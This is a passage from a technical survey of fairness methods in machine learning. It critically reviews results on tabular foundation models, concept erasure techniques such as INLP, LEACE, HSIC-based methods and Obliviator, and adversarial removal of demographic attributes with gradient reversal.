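Kenfack and colleagues recommend adjusting only the example rows and leaving the new person's row unchanged, so the developer no longer needs the new person's S. With this change, TabPFN's accuracy in predicting sex on ACS Income fell to 53.8%, and its income predictions became fairer than with unaltered rows. But the low accuracy doesn't show that the new rows have lost their information about sex. The adjusted examples represent the data differently from the new rows, so the model can't apply what it learned from the examples. A probe trained on unaltered rows could still find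 S in the new ones.

The uncertainty method was the most useful of the three. The researchers set aside a fifth of the data and trained a classifier on half of it to estimate p̂, the probability that a row has S = 1. On the other half, they computed the error |s − p̂| for each row and took its 95th percentile, τ. They then kept an example row only if both values of S were within τ of its p̂, that is, if

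1 − τ ≤ p̂ ≤ τ.

If τ is 0.8, a row stays in the context when the classifier's probability for "woman" is between 20% and 80%. Rows with obvious proxies for sex drop out, so the model has less chance to learn that feminine-looking records go with low incomes. The filter changes what the model can learn from the context about the new person's row, but leaves the row itself unchanged.

The method worked best where the original gap was large. On the CelebA table, it reduced the true positive rate gap from 12.0 to 3.5 points. On the census task about public health insurance, the gap grew from 5.1 to 7.8 points and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.6%. TabPFN could predict sex with 91.4% accuracy in that dataset, so the rows where its prediction was uncertain were probably few and unusual. Kenfack and colleagues call the improvement consistent, which is too strong for these results.

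They also compared TabPFN with prompted language models on UCI Adult. With uncertain examples, TabPFN was 82.1% accurate and had a true positive rate gap of 3.9 points. With the examples that Hu and colleagues recommend, GPT-3.5 was 77.9% accurate and had a gap of 10.9 points.

When the researchers gave TabPFN between 100 and 5,000 example rows, unfairness rose slightly and then levelled off at around 700 rows. The toy model behaves similarly, since more rows make it more likely to treat a difference between the groups as real. TabDPT learned from real tables, yet it was often as fair as the other two models or fairer. Real tables may contain prejudice, but a model that works on numbers rather than column names probably has difficulty connecting a new column to the sex column in an earlier table.

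### Shortcuts and missing people

Pretraining on causal mechanisms might still help indirectly, if it made the model less likely to use misleading correlations. Liu, Khalil and Goel tested this by adding an artificial feature to four datasets. In the example rows, it averaged 1 for people with a positive label and 0 for everyone else. In the test rows, they changed the 1 to −1, so that the feature pointed the wrong way. They then counted how many predictions stayed the same:

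| Dataset | TabPFN | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 87% | 70% | 51% |
| Bank customers | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| UCI Adult | 82% | 85% | 82% |
| Law students | 27% | 62% | 25% |

They conclude that TabPFN is robust to spurious correlations, but their table clearly supports that only for heart disease. On the law data, TabPFN's accuracy fell to 21%, which they attribute to extreme imbalances in the groups and labels. Another, simpler reason may be that TabPFN cannot tell a shortcut from a real cause when every example row supports the shortcut. It will then avoid the shortcut only if the other columns already predict the label well, as they do in the heart data, where TabPFN was 96% accurate without the artificial feature.

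The fairness figures from this test are hard to interpret because the models differed in accuracy. On the heart data, logistic regression had a demographic parity gap of 0.07 and an accuracy of 49%, while TabPFN had a gap of 0.25 and an accuracy of 87%.

Another of their tests simulates data in which people are missing for a reason. For UCI Adult, they drew 500 example rows after deleting 70% of a subgroup of women with long working hours, assuming such women are less willing to report their income. Compared with an unbiased sample of the same size, TabPFN's demographic parity gap rose from 0.16 to 0.23, and the random forest's from 0.12 to 0.16. Both models' accuracy fell from 86% to 81%. Pretraining couldn't make up for the missing women, because nothing in the remaining rows indicates that they exist. On the law data, removing minority students with high test scores reduced every model's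 equalized odds gap, so missing people don't always make the measured gap worse.

Schiffman's *Do Foundation Models Learn Fair Representations?* compared TabPFN with three conventional models on ordinary test data. On UCI Adult, the true positive rate gap between the sexes was 0.099 for TabPFN, 0.102 for logistic regression, 0.088 for a random forest and 0.084 for boosted trees. None of the differences was statistically significant. With a separate cut-off for each group, TabPFN's gap fell to 0.025 and its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 84.9%. Logistic regression's gap with separate cut-offs was 0.029. Schiffman emphasises that this is 3.4 times as fair as TabPFN without them, but that comparison applies separate cut-offs to only one of the two models. Separate cut-offs worked about as well for TabPFN as for the older models.

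### Fine-tuning a tabular model

A developer can also continue training a tabular foundation model on the task. Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models*, did this with six models and measured fairness on nine datasets. They either updated all the weights on labelled rows in the ordinary way or trained in *episodes*. In each episode, the model is given some rows as examples and predicts the labels of others, as it would in use. The table gives averages over the datasets for three of the models.

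| Model | Fine-tuning | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | None | 0.307 | 87.1% |
| TabPFN | All weights, ordinary | 0.307 | 87.3% |
| TabICL | None | 0.290 | 87.4% |
| TabICL | All weights, ordinary | 0.055 | 45.8% |
| OrionBiX | None | 0.333 | 87.8% |
| OrionBiX | Episodes | 0.202 | 87.4% |

TabICL's smaller gap is not a real gain in fairness, because fine-tuning ruined its predictions. OrionBiX is the only model that clearly improved. Its equalized odds gap also fell, from 0.270 to 0.162, with almost no loss of accuracy, but the paper doesn't explain why. TabPFN's gap did not change. Its results for the two kinds of fine-tuning are identical to four decimal places, so either fine-tuning hardly changed the model or one set of figures is a mistake.

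Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't encourage fairness, because its loss rewards only correct labels. FairPFN and a later model by Kenfack and colleagues add a fairness objective to training.

### Pretraining on health records

Medical researchers often have many more unlabelled records than labelled ones. They can pretrain a model on all the records and use the labels only for fine-tuning. *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* (Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this makes a model fairer than training it on labels from the start. It uses three datasets, all tables of measurements over time. MIMIC has 48 hours of intensive-care data on about 18,100 patients, used to predict death in hospital. MESA has movement and light readings from about 1,800 sleepers, used to tell sleep from waking. GLOBEM has phone and wearable-sensor data from 497 people, used to detect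 depression.

For pretraining, they made two altered copies of each recording, for example by rescaling it or reversing its sign. They trained a small network to give the two copies similar vectors and different recordings dissimilar ones. They then added a classification head and fine-tuned the network with the labels, freezing different layers in different runs. The best version froze only the middle of three layers.

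The fairness measure is based on how far certain ratios between groups are from 1. These include the ratio of selection rates and the ratio of false positive rates. If a model flags 8% of one group and 10% of another, the ratio is 0.8 and the deviation is 0.2.

| Dataset | Average deviation, labels only | Average deviation, pretrained | AUC, labels only | AUC, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.839 | 0.829 |
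| MESA | no significant difference | no significant difference | 0.830 | 0.811 |
| GLOBEM | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.534 | 0.524 |

The paper's headline figure, a fairness gain of up to 30%, comes from the GLOBEM result. But neither GLOBEM model clearly beats guessing at detecting depression, since both AUC confidence intervals include 0.5, the score for guessing. For users with disabilities, the pretrained model's AUC was 0.323 and the other model's was 0.613, but this group is so small that both figures are very uncertain.

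The 13% improvement on MIMIC is more meaningful, since both models predict death well, but part of the evidence still reflects slightly worse predictions for everyone. The AUC for Black patients was 0.077 below the overall AUC with labels only and 0.070 below it with pretraining. This gap narrowed because the overall AUC fell more than the AUC for Black patients, which went from 0.762 to 0.759.

Yfantidou and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because it doesn't use labels, which may contain human prejudice. This explanation fits MIMIC poorly, because the label there is death in hospital, which is a recorded fact even if unequal treatment contributed to it. Another possibility is that pretraining helps when labels are scarce. When the team gave both models the same small number of labelled patients from each ethnic group, the pretrained model's fairness improved faster once it had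 at least 40 per group.

The two models' internal representations were more similar for Hispanic patients, for whom both predicted well, than for Black patients, for whom both predicted worse. This suggests that the two kinds of training pick up different patterns in groups for which the models predict worse, but it doesn't show which patterns are better.

In this setting, the backbone brings no stereotypes from elsewhere, because the pretraining records and the labelled ones describe the same population. It can still pass on the imbalance between groups in those records. In both kinds of model, AUC differed much more from the overall figure for groups that made up less than about 35% of the people. Pretraining without labels doesn't correct that imbalance, so a hospital that pretrains on its own records also needs enough unlabelled records from its smaller groups.

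## Whether sensitive information can be erased from a frozen representation

Concept erasure is an option for developers who find that a backbone's vectors encode sex, race or age but cannot retrain the backbone. They fit a function r once, on people whose sensitive attribute S is recorded, then apply it to everyone's vector Z and train the task head on Z′ = r(Z).

Erasure methods differ in which classifiers they reduce to guessing the sensitive attribute. *Linear guardedness* covers only linear classifiers, while *nonlinear guardedness* covers all classifiers. Limiting the demographic parity gap of every possible head requires nonlinear guardedness.

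### Deleting one direction at a time

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, is the method with which Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors. It trains a linear classifier to predict S, which yields a list of weights w, and deletes from every vector the part that points along w:

z′ = z − ((w · z) / (w · w)) w.

Now w · z′ = 0 for everyone, so that classifier gives everyone the same score. INLP then trains a new classifier on the resulting vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

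A small example shows why one round is not enough. Suppose Z consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and eight people have the vectors below. The last column is for LEACE, the method described next.

| Group | Original vector | z₁ − z₂ | Vector after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 2) | 4 | (1.6, 0.9) |
| A | (6, 0) | 6 | (3.2, −0.7) |
| A | (2, 2) | 0 | (0.8, 1.7) |
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | (2.4, 0.1) |
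| B | (2, 1) | 1 | (1.6, 0.9) |
| B | (2, −1) | 3 | (3.2, −0.7) |
| B | (−2, 1) | −3 | (0.8, 1.7) |
| B | (−2, −1) | −1 | (2.4, 0.1) |

Linear regression gives both numbers the same weight, so w = (1, 1). Guessing A whenever z₁ + z₂ exceeds 2.5 is right for six of the eight people. Deleting this direction turns each vector into half of (z₁ − z₂, z₂ − z₁), so only the difference between the two numbers remains. But guessing A whenever the difference exceeds 1.5 is also right for six of the eight. A second round of INLP deletes the difference as well, so every vector becomes (0, 0), which contains no information about S or anything else.

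Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions and can lose a few without much harm, but INLP may need dozens of rounds. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to try to remove 18 part-of-speech categories, such as noun and verb, from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. A linear classifier still did better than guessing after 20 rounds, which deleted 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for their own method.

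### Equal means and LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is based on a theorem that a representation linearly guards S exactly when the average vector is the same in every group.

One direction of the proof uses convex losses, such as squared error and the log loss of logistic regression. For these, replacing a set of predictions by their average never raises the average loss. Take any weights w and constant b, and let μ be the average vector that all groups share. Averaging the vectors within each group gives

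E[loss(w · Z + b, S)] ≥ E[loss(w · E[Z | S] + b, S)] = E[loss(w · μ + b, S)].

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives everyone the same score, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant.

Conversely, suppose that the best linear predictor under log loss is a constant. Then the gradient with respect to the weights is zero at w = 0. With two groups, and p as the share of people with S = 1, this means E[(p − S)Z] = 0, so every coordinate of Z has zero covariance with S. That covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' averages of Z, so the averages are equal.

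Many maps can equalise the averages. LEACE is the affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that does so while moving the vectors as little as possible in mean squared distance. Its general formula is

r(z) = z − W⁺ P W (z − μ).

The matrix W rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P picks out the directions in which the rescaled data covary with S, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, the formula reduces to

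r(z) = z − δ (w · (z − μ)) / (w · δ),

where δ is the difference between the two groups' averages and w = Σ⁺δ, the direction that linear regression finds (Σ⁺ is the inverse of Z's covariance matrix, or its pseudoinverse if it has no inverse). Both methods use w to measure how strongly a vector points to one group. INLP then subtracts along w, and LEACE subtracts along δ.

In the example, the groups' averages are (4, 1) and (0, 0), so δ = (4, 1), μ = (2, 0.5) and w · δ = 5. For the group A member at (6, 2), w · (z − μ) = 8 − 2.5 = 5.5, so LEACE subtracts 5.5/5 = 1.1 times δ, which leaves (1.6, 0.9). It moves the group B member at (2, 1) to the same point. After erasure, both groups occupy the same four points, and one dimension of useful variation remains. The groups match exactly because group A is a copy of group B shifted by δ, so they differ only in their averages.

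LEACE reduced a logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender from BERT's vectors to chance on the Bias in Bios dataset. An occupation classifier was 77.3% accurate on the vectors after erasure, compared with 79.3% on the originals.

### What a linear guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns expected loss, but a selection decision applies a cut-off to a score. Suppose that after erasure a head gives three members of group A the scores −1, −1 and 2, and gives three members of group B a score of 0 each. Both groups average 0, as the theorem requires, but a cut-off at −0.5 selects everyone in B and only one of the three in A. The statistical parity that Belrose and colleagues list among the consequences of linear guardedness can therefore hold only for average scores, not for selection rates. A linear head on vectors that LEACE has processed can still have a demographic parity gap.

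The guarantee also covers only the sample used to fit the map. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used CelebA photographs that four image models had turned into vectors, with 85 pairs of one attribute as the task and another as S. A linear probe's AUC was exactly 0.5 in every case on the fitting sample, but 0.54 to 0.55 on photographs of new people, because averages differ slightly between samples. This part of the leakage is small, and it shrinks as the fitting sample grows relative to the length of the vectors.

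The larger gap is between linear and nonlinear classifiers, as an example with four points shows. Suppose group 0 consists of people at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group 1 of people at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each point. The product of the two coordinates then determines S, as in the earlier probing example. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE leaves every vector unchanged. Yet a network with two hidden units can identify everyone's group correctly by computing |z₁ + z₂|, which is 2 for group 0 and 0 for group 1.

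Trained backbones resemble the four points much more than the eight. On the same photographs of new people, a small neural network recovered S from the LEACE-processed vectors with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.90. Among photographs with the same task label, the probe kept 92% to 97% of its original advantage over guessing after LEACE.

Linear erasure of text vectors has the same weakness. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, removed gender from word vectors with several methods, then trained a linear and a nonlinear support vector machine to predict gender from the results. Guessing would be right about half the time.

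| Method | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| R-LACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernelized erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| Gradient-based projection | 56.6% | 69.9% |

R-LACE finds a linear projection by training it against a linear adversary. Kernelized erasure first maps the vectors into a larger set of nonlinear features and performs linear erasure there. It was meant to protect against nonlinear classifiers too, but it did worst, because it hides the sensitive attribute S only from classifiers that are linear in those particular features.

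Gradient-based projection is Iskander and colleagues' own method and a nonlinear version of INLP. It trains a small neural network whose score f(z) is positive for one group and negative for the other, and then moves each vector towards the boundary where the network cannot decide:

z′ = z − f(z) ∇f(z) / ‖∇f(z)‖².

When f is linear, this step is the same as INLP's. Like INLP, the method repeats the step with new networks. It removed far more sensitive information than the other methods, but a probe of a different type from the network it trained against still predicted the sensitive attribute correctly 70% of the time.

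### Measuring dependence of every kind

Each of these methods removes what one kind of classifier can use. A more direct approach is to measure and reduce any dependence between Z′ and S. The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation could in principle measure this, but it requires a search over all functions. The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) sums squared covariances over a large family of smooth functions and needs no search, because it can be computed from a table of similarities between people.

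Let K be the table whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between the vectors of persons i and j, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. Let Lᵢⱼ be 1 if the two belong to the same group and 0 if not. For n people,

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(K H L H),

where multiplying by H subtracts the row and column averages. For two equally large groups this simplifies to a quarter of the difference between two averages, the similarity of people in the same group and the similarity of people in different groups. If group membership has nothing to do with where people's vectors lie, the two averages are equal and HSIC is zero. For the usual similarity measure, the Gaussian kernel, the reverse also holds, and HSIC is zero only if Z′ and S are independent.

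The four points illustrate this, with similarity defined as exp(−distance²/4). Two people from the same group are equally likely to be at the same point (similarity 1) or at opposite corners (similarity 0.135), so their average similarity is 0.568. Two people from different groups are always at neighbouring corners, with similarity 0.368. HSIC is therefore (0.568 − 0.368)/4 = 0.05, although the covariance between Z and S is zero.

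Saillenfest and Lemberger use the closely related *maximum mean discrepancy*, which measures the distance between two groups' distributions and, for two groups, is zero in the same cases as HSIC. Their method, *density matching*, keeps only r directions of the representation, trained so that the groups' distributions within them match as closely as possible. For the four points, it could keep z₁ and drop z₂, since z₁ is 1 for half of each group and −1 for the other half. Running a version of LEACE first helps, because matching alone tends to leave some of the strong linear signal.

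The choice of r trades off removing gender information against keeping occupation accuracy. On Bias in Bios, with 150 of BERT's 768 directions kept, a gender probe reached 55.9% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the larger group, and occupation accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 directions, gender probe accuracy and occupation accuracy were both 54.1%. The table compares these results with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train a network to spread out the vectors within each group until the groups no longer form clusters.

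| Method | Gender probe, biographies | Occupation accuracy | Dialect probe, tweets | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| Density matching | 55.9% | 65.5% | 57.2% | 70.2% |

Density matching did better on the biographies and worse on the tweets, where it had to discard all but 15 of 300 directions. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of projections. If a network encodes an attribute nonlinearly across many directions, a projection can only remove it by deleting all of them.

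### Obliviator

Obliviator, from Akbari and colleagues, replaces the projection with a neural network and works in rounds. Each round has two steps.

In the first step, an encoder turns the round's input, Zᵢ, into new vectors Z′. Training minimises

HSIC(Z′, S) − a · HSIC(Z′, Z) − b · HSIC(Z′, Zᵢ) − c · HSIC(Z′, Y),

where Z is the original representation and a, b and c are weights. The first term removes dependence on S. The others reward Z′ for staying dependent on the original vectors, on the round's input and, if the developer has task labels, on Y.

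The second step finds functions of Z′ that correlate as strongly as possible with Z, Zᵢ and Y but have no correlation with S. Linear algebra gives an exact solution. The values of these functions become the input for the next round, which makes useful information easier for the next encoder to find. Akbari and colleagues prefer many small steps because the goals conflict, and a single long optimisation tends to lose the weaker parts of the useful information.

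The researchers continued erasing until the strongest of their ten probes was close to guessing. Obliviator reached that point on all three datasets, which were Bias in Bios and two sets of tweets, one for predicting sentiment and one for predicting whether a tweet mentions another user. On BERT vectors fine-tuned for the task, the best older method left the strongest probe 14 points above guessing on the biographies, 13 on the sentiment tweets and 12 on the mention tweets. On frozen BERT, without task labels, the gaps were 8, 9 and 12 points.

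These figures are hard to reconcile with the previous table, where probes predicted gender only about three points better than guessing after KRaM was applied to frozen BERT. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained their own versions of FaRM and KRaM, which may explain some of the difference. They also tested with small neural networks from a standard software library, which probably detected less leakage than Akbari and colleagues' ten probes.

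Erasure with Obliviator usually lowers task accuracy. The drop was slight on the tweets when the encoder had task labels, and larger on the biographies. It also depended on the backbone. Occupation accuracy was higher on Llama and DeepSeek vectors than on BERT vectors at every level of gender leakage. With occupation labels, completely erasing gender from DeepSeek's vectors lowered accuracy only mildly. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes more from how a particular model entangles gender with occupation than from any unavoidable link between the two.

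### Reconstructing the input without S

The autoencoder of Simai and colleagues gives a cleaner account of what erasure should preserve. An encoder e turns the vector z into z′ = e(z), and a decoder d tries to rebuild z from z′ and the person's recorded S. Training minimises

average ‖z − d(e(z), s)‖² + λ · HSIC(Z′, S).

The decoder receives S separately, so Z′ does not have to contain it, and the HSIC term penalises any trace of S that remains. The reconstruction term forces Z′ to keep everything else. After training, the developer discards the decoder and uses only the encoder, which does not require S for new people.

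The ideal outcome is possible for the four points. The encoder can output z₁, which is independent of the group S, and the decoder can recover z₂ from z₁ and S, since z₂ = z₁ in group 0 and z₂ = −z₁ in group 1. The original vector takes four equally likely values, so it holds two bits of information. The encoder removes the bit that gives S and keeps the other.

The general argument takes one line. Z′ is a function of Z, so if Z′ is independent of S, the information that Z′ keeps about Z is

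I(Z; Z′) = I(S; Z′) + I(Z; Z′ | S) = 0 + H(Z | S) − H(Z | Z′, S),

where H(Z | S) is the average number of bits needed to specify Z for someone who knows S. The first of these two terms does not depend on the encoder. The second is zero if the decoder reconstructs Z perfectly, and then no representation independent of S can retain more. Perfect reconstruction plus independence is therefore sufficient for ideal erasure. Nothing guarantees that training a real network on a finite sample reaches either condition.

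This also explains a weakness of Obliviator. HSIC is a reliable test of independence but a poor measure of how much information remains. Multiplying every vector in Z′ by 0.001 loses no information but brings HSIC(Z′, Z) close to zero. Maximising HSIC(Z′, Z) can favour vectors that suit the chosen similarity measure over those that keep the most information.

The table compares the two methods on Bias in Bios at equal levels of gender leakage. Always guessing the larger gender group is correct 53.7% of the time. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions without and with occupation labels. The autoencoder uses no occupation labels.

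| Backbone | Gender probe | Occupation, unmodified | Occupation, Obliviator | Occupation, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | not reported | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 84.8% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama | about 63% | 83.4% | 66–74% | 81% |

The autoencoder kept more occupation accuracy than Obliviator on every backbone, which means that much of Obliviator's accuracy loss comes from its method. The autoencoder was also faster, taking about 9 minutes for its longest run on BERT's vectors, compared with 25 minutes for 15 rounds of Obliviator. On the mention tweets, the autoencoder matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels.

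These results qualify the claim that erasure reduces accuracy less on stronger models. DeepSeek's erased vectors gave higher occupation accuracy than BERT's, but they had started higher, and the autoencoder lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 8.5 points and BERT's by 6.5. Obliviator lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by at least 15 points in these runs. Llama lost only about two points, but its vectors still leaked more sensitive information. All the figures are slightly optimistic, since Simai and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and reported the one with the best trade-off.

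### When S and the task overlap

The theory behind the autoencoder assumes that a vector combines S with other content that is independent of S. Gender and occupation are not independent in Bias in Bios, and similar dependencies exist in most data about people.

Simai and colleagues simulated violations of the assumption. The content consisted of three random numbers, and S was a category with four values. They varied how strongly S depended on the first number, from not at all to completely. A probe's accuracy on S stayed at the guessing level of 25% throughout. The second and third numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable from Z′, while information about the first gradually disappeared as S depended on it more strongly. In this simulation, violating the assumption therefore caused a loss of content but no extra leakage. However, the vectors had only 16 numbers, and S depended on only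 one of the three content numbers.

He and colleagues identify a cost that better training cannot avoid. Recall the 1,000 applicants, of whom half of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. Suppose a linear score on the erased vectors is on average one point higher for qualified people than for unqualified people, in both groups. LEACE forces the two groups to have equal averages. If unqualified people in the two groups average m_A and m_B, then

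m_A + 0.5 = m_B + 0.3,

so m_A is 0.2 lower than m_B. An unqualified member of A now scores lower on average than an unqualified member of B, and the same is true of the qualified. Erasing S from the whole population has made it visible within each class. He and colleagues prove the general statement. If S and Y are associated, no representation that keeps a linear signal about Y can linearly guard S both overall and within each class of Y.

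The effect was large in their medical example, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and S was whether the image showed a chest tube, a sign that the patient had been treated. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, but a probe given the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870. A variant that equalises the group averages within each diagnosis kept the task's AUC at 0.865 with almost the same leakage, 0.767. By design, this variant lets Z′ reveal whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube.

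Full independence does not remove this problem. Suppose Y and S are independent coin flips, and Z′ is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Z′ is independent of S, but anyone who also knows Y can work out S exactly.

The sample used for fitting matters too. Akbari and colleagues erased dialect from tweets after skewing the mix of dialect and sentiment. In one version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. Obliviator lost more sentiment accuracy as the skew increased, which they attribute to biased estimates of HSIC. Part of the loss may be unavoidable on such data. With equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, the share of happy tweets differs between the dialects by 60 percentage points, so by the bound on demographic parity no classifier on dialect-free vectors could exceed 70% accuracy on tweets skewed in the same way. If future tweets are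 balanced, the developer loses that accuracy because of a link between dialect and sentiment that exists only in the fitting sample.

### Why passing every probe is not proof

Simai and colleagues tested their erased BERT vectors with three further kinds of probe. On the mention tweets, where guessing is right about half the time, a neural network identified the dialect with 52.9% accuracy and a support vector machine with 56.0%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each tweet according to the most similar training examples, reached 57.3%. The neural network alone would have revealed less than half of the leakage that the nearest-neighbour classifier found. Because the two dialects are equally common, a decision rule that followed the nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions would select tweets in one dialect about 15 percentage points more often than tweets in the other.

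The researchers also ran their label-shuffling test on the erased vectors. The test had rejected independence in every sample of unmodified BERT vectors. At the 5% level they used, it would reject independence by chance in about one sample in 20.

| Erased vectors | Samples of 1,000 | Samples of 2,000 | Samples of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention tweets | 0 of 20 fail | 4 of 20 fail | 13 of 20 fail |
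| Sentiment tweets | 0 of 20 fail | 4 of 20 fail | 10 of 20 fail |

The autoencoder reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 67, but some dependence remained. The researchers found no evidence against independence with 1,000 tweets, but they detected the dependence with more data.

Some maps also hide S without removing it. If a function r has an inverse, r(Z) contains exactly as much information about S as Z does, and anyone who knows r can undo it. Simai and colleagues demonstrated this with toxicity in the vectors of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. A map that gives toxic and non-toxic prompts the same averages and covariances reduced a probe's accuracy from 86.8% to 71.3%. When they inverted the map before training the probe, its accuracy was 84.9%. Projections and LEACE have no inverse. Saillenfest and Lemberger object that FaRM and KRaM train functions that are invertible in principle and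 only become nearly non-invertible during training.

Even an unlimited number of ordinary probes could not certify that S has been erased. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, in general, it is infeasible to edit vectors so that the other content survives but no nonlinear classifier can recover S. They point out that a vector could contain S in encrypted form. Without the key, the encrypted value would look like random noise, so every practical probe would score at chance, but someone with the key could still read S. Pretraining is unlikely to encrypt anyone's gender, and the conjecture does not rule out good results on biographies and tweets. Belrose and colleagues see one way around the difficulty, which is for a developer who knows the process that generated the data to break the link between S and the vectors at its source.

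## Removing sensitive information during fine-tuning or pretraining

Concept erasure is applied to the vectors of a finished backbone. A developer who is going to train the network anyway, either on one task or from scratch, can instead change the training objective to push information about S out of Z. Madras and colleagues did this by alternating updates to an encoder and an adversary. Many later methods use gradient reversal to update both in one step.

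### Gradient reversal step by step

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced gradient reversal to train a classifier on labelled examples from one source so that it also worked on examples from another. The method trains the network to produce features that look alike for both sources. The same procedure hides gender if the features are trained to look alike across genders instead.

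The network has three parts. An *encoder* turns the input into Z, a *task head* predicts Y from Z, and an *S head*, the adversary, predicts S from Z. Let L_Y and L_S be the losses of the two heads. For each batch of examples, training does the following:

1. The encoder computes Z, and both heads make their predictions from it.
2. The training program works backwards from L_Y and L_S to find how each weight affects them.
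3. Each head's weights move in the direction that reduces that head's own loss, so the S head gets better at recognising S.
4. The encoder's weights move in the direction that reduces L_Y and increases L_S.

With θ for the encoder's weights and η for the size of a step, the last update is

θ ← θ − η (∂L_Y/∂θ − λ ∂L_S/∂θ),

where λ sets how strongly training penalises information about S. The *gradient reversal layer* makes this easy to program. It sits between the encoder and the S head and has no weights of its own. On the way forward it passes Z through unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. No ordinary function does both, so Ganin and Lempitsky call it a "pseudo-function". The developer can now minimise the single combined loss L_Y + L_S with standard software. Without the layer, minimising the same loss would make Z reveal more about S.

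Suppose one coordinate of Z helps predict both occupation and gender, and the gradients of the occupation and gender losses with respect to it are −0.5 and −0.3. Ordinary training on both losses would add these to get −0.8 and raise the coordinate. Reversal with λ = 1 gives −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, so training still raises the coordinate, but only a quarter as fast. With λ = 2 the sum is +0.1, so training lowers the coordinate, losing some information about occupation in order to hide gender.

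The justification for the method assumes an ideal adversary. If the S head is the best possible predictor of S from Z, its loss equals the uncertainty about S that remains once Z is known:

L_S = H(S | Z) = H(S) − I(S; Z).

If the S head were optimal, minimising L_Y − λL_S would be the same as minimising L_Y + λ I(S; Z), because H(S) does not depend on the encoder. Training would then penalise exactly the information that Z holds about S. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the aim as making the two feature distributions as indistinguishable as possible for the classifier. But a real S head is a small network that takes one step at a time while the encoder keeps changing, so the encoder can raise L_S just as well by encoding the information in a form that this head does not detect.

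### A fresh classifier still finds the attribute

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked how often that happens. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentions another user. A gradient reversal layer connected each encoder to an adversary that predicted the author's dialect, gender or age. As in later work on these tweets, dialect stood in for race. They balanced every dataset, so guessing was right half the time.

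During training, the adversary's accuracy dropped to about 50% and stayed there. To a developer who stopped at this point, the attribute would have appeared to be gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets.

| Task and attribute | New classifier, encoder trained without adversary | New classifier, encoder trained with adversary | Task accuracy without and with adversary |
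|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dialect | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, dialect | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

For sentiment and dialect, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% and the new classifier's was 56.0%. In the best case, adversarial training removed about half of the classifier's accuracy above chance, but for gender it removed almost none. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the new classifier's accuracy on dialect rose to 59.7%. Given the relation between probe accuracy and decisions, someone could use those vectors to select tweets in one dialect about 19 percentage points more often than tweets in the other.

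Overfitting alone does not explain why dialect could still be predicted from the encoder's vectors, because the encoder had not removed dialect even from the tweets it was trained on. Elazar and Goldberg trained new classifiers on nine tenths of the training vectors, and these still predicted dialect with 62.2% accuracy on the remaining tenth. Rare words may be part of the explanation. The tweets that at least nine out of ten independently trained classifiers got right contained rarer words than the tweets on which the classifiers disagreed. The encoder has few chances to adjust to a rare word, and that word may be used almost entirely by one group.

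Making the adversary stronger helped only sometimes. A larger hidden layer reduced leakage for gender but not for dialect. Raising λ to 5 left the sentiment classifier at 50%, no better than guessing. Using five adversaries lowered dialect leakage from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the main task failed to train. When the researchers skewed the data so that dialect and sentiment were correlated, larger adversaries made leakage worse. New classifiers reached up to 69.4% accuracy, compared with 60.6% with the standard adversary.

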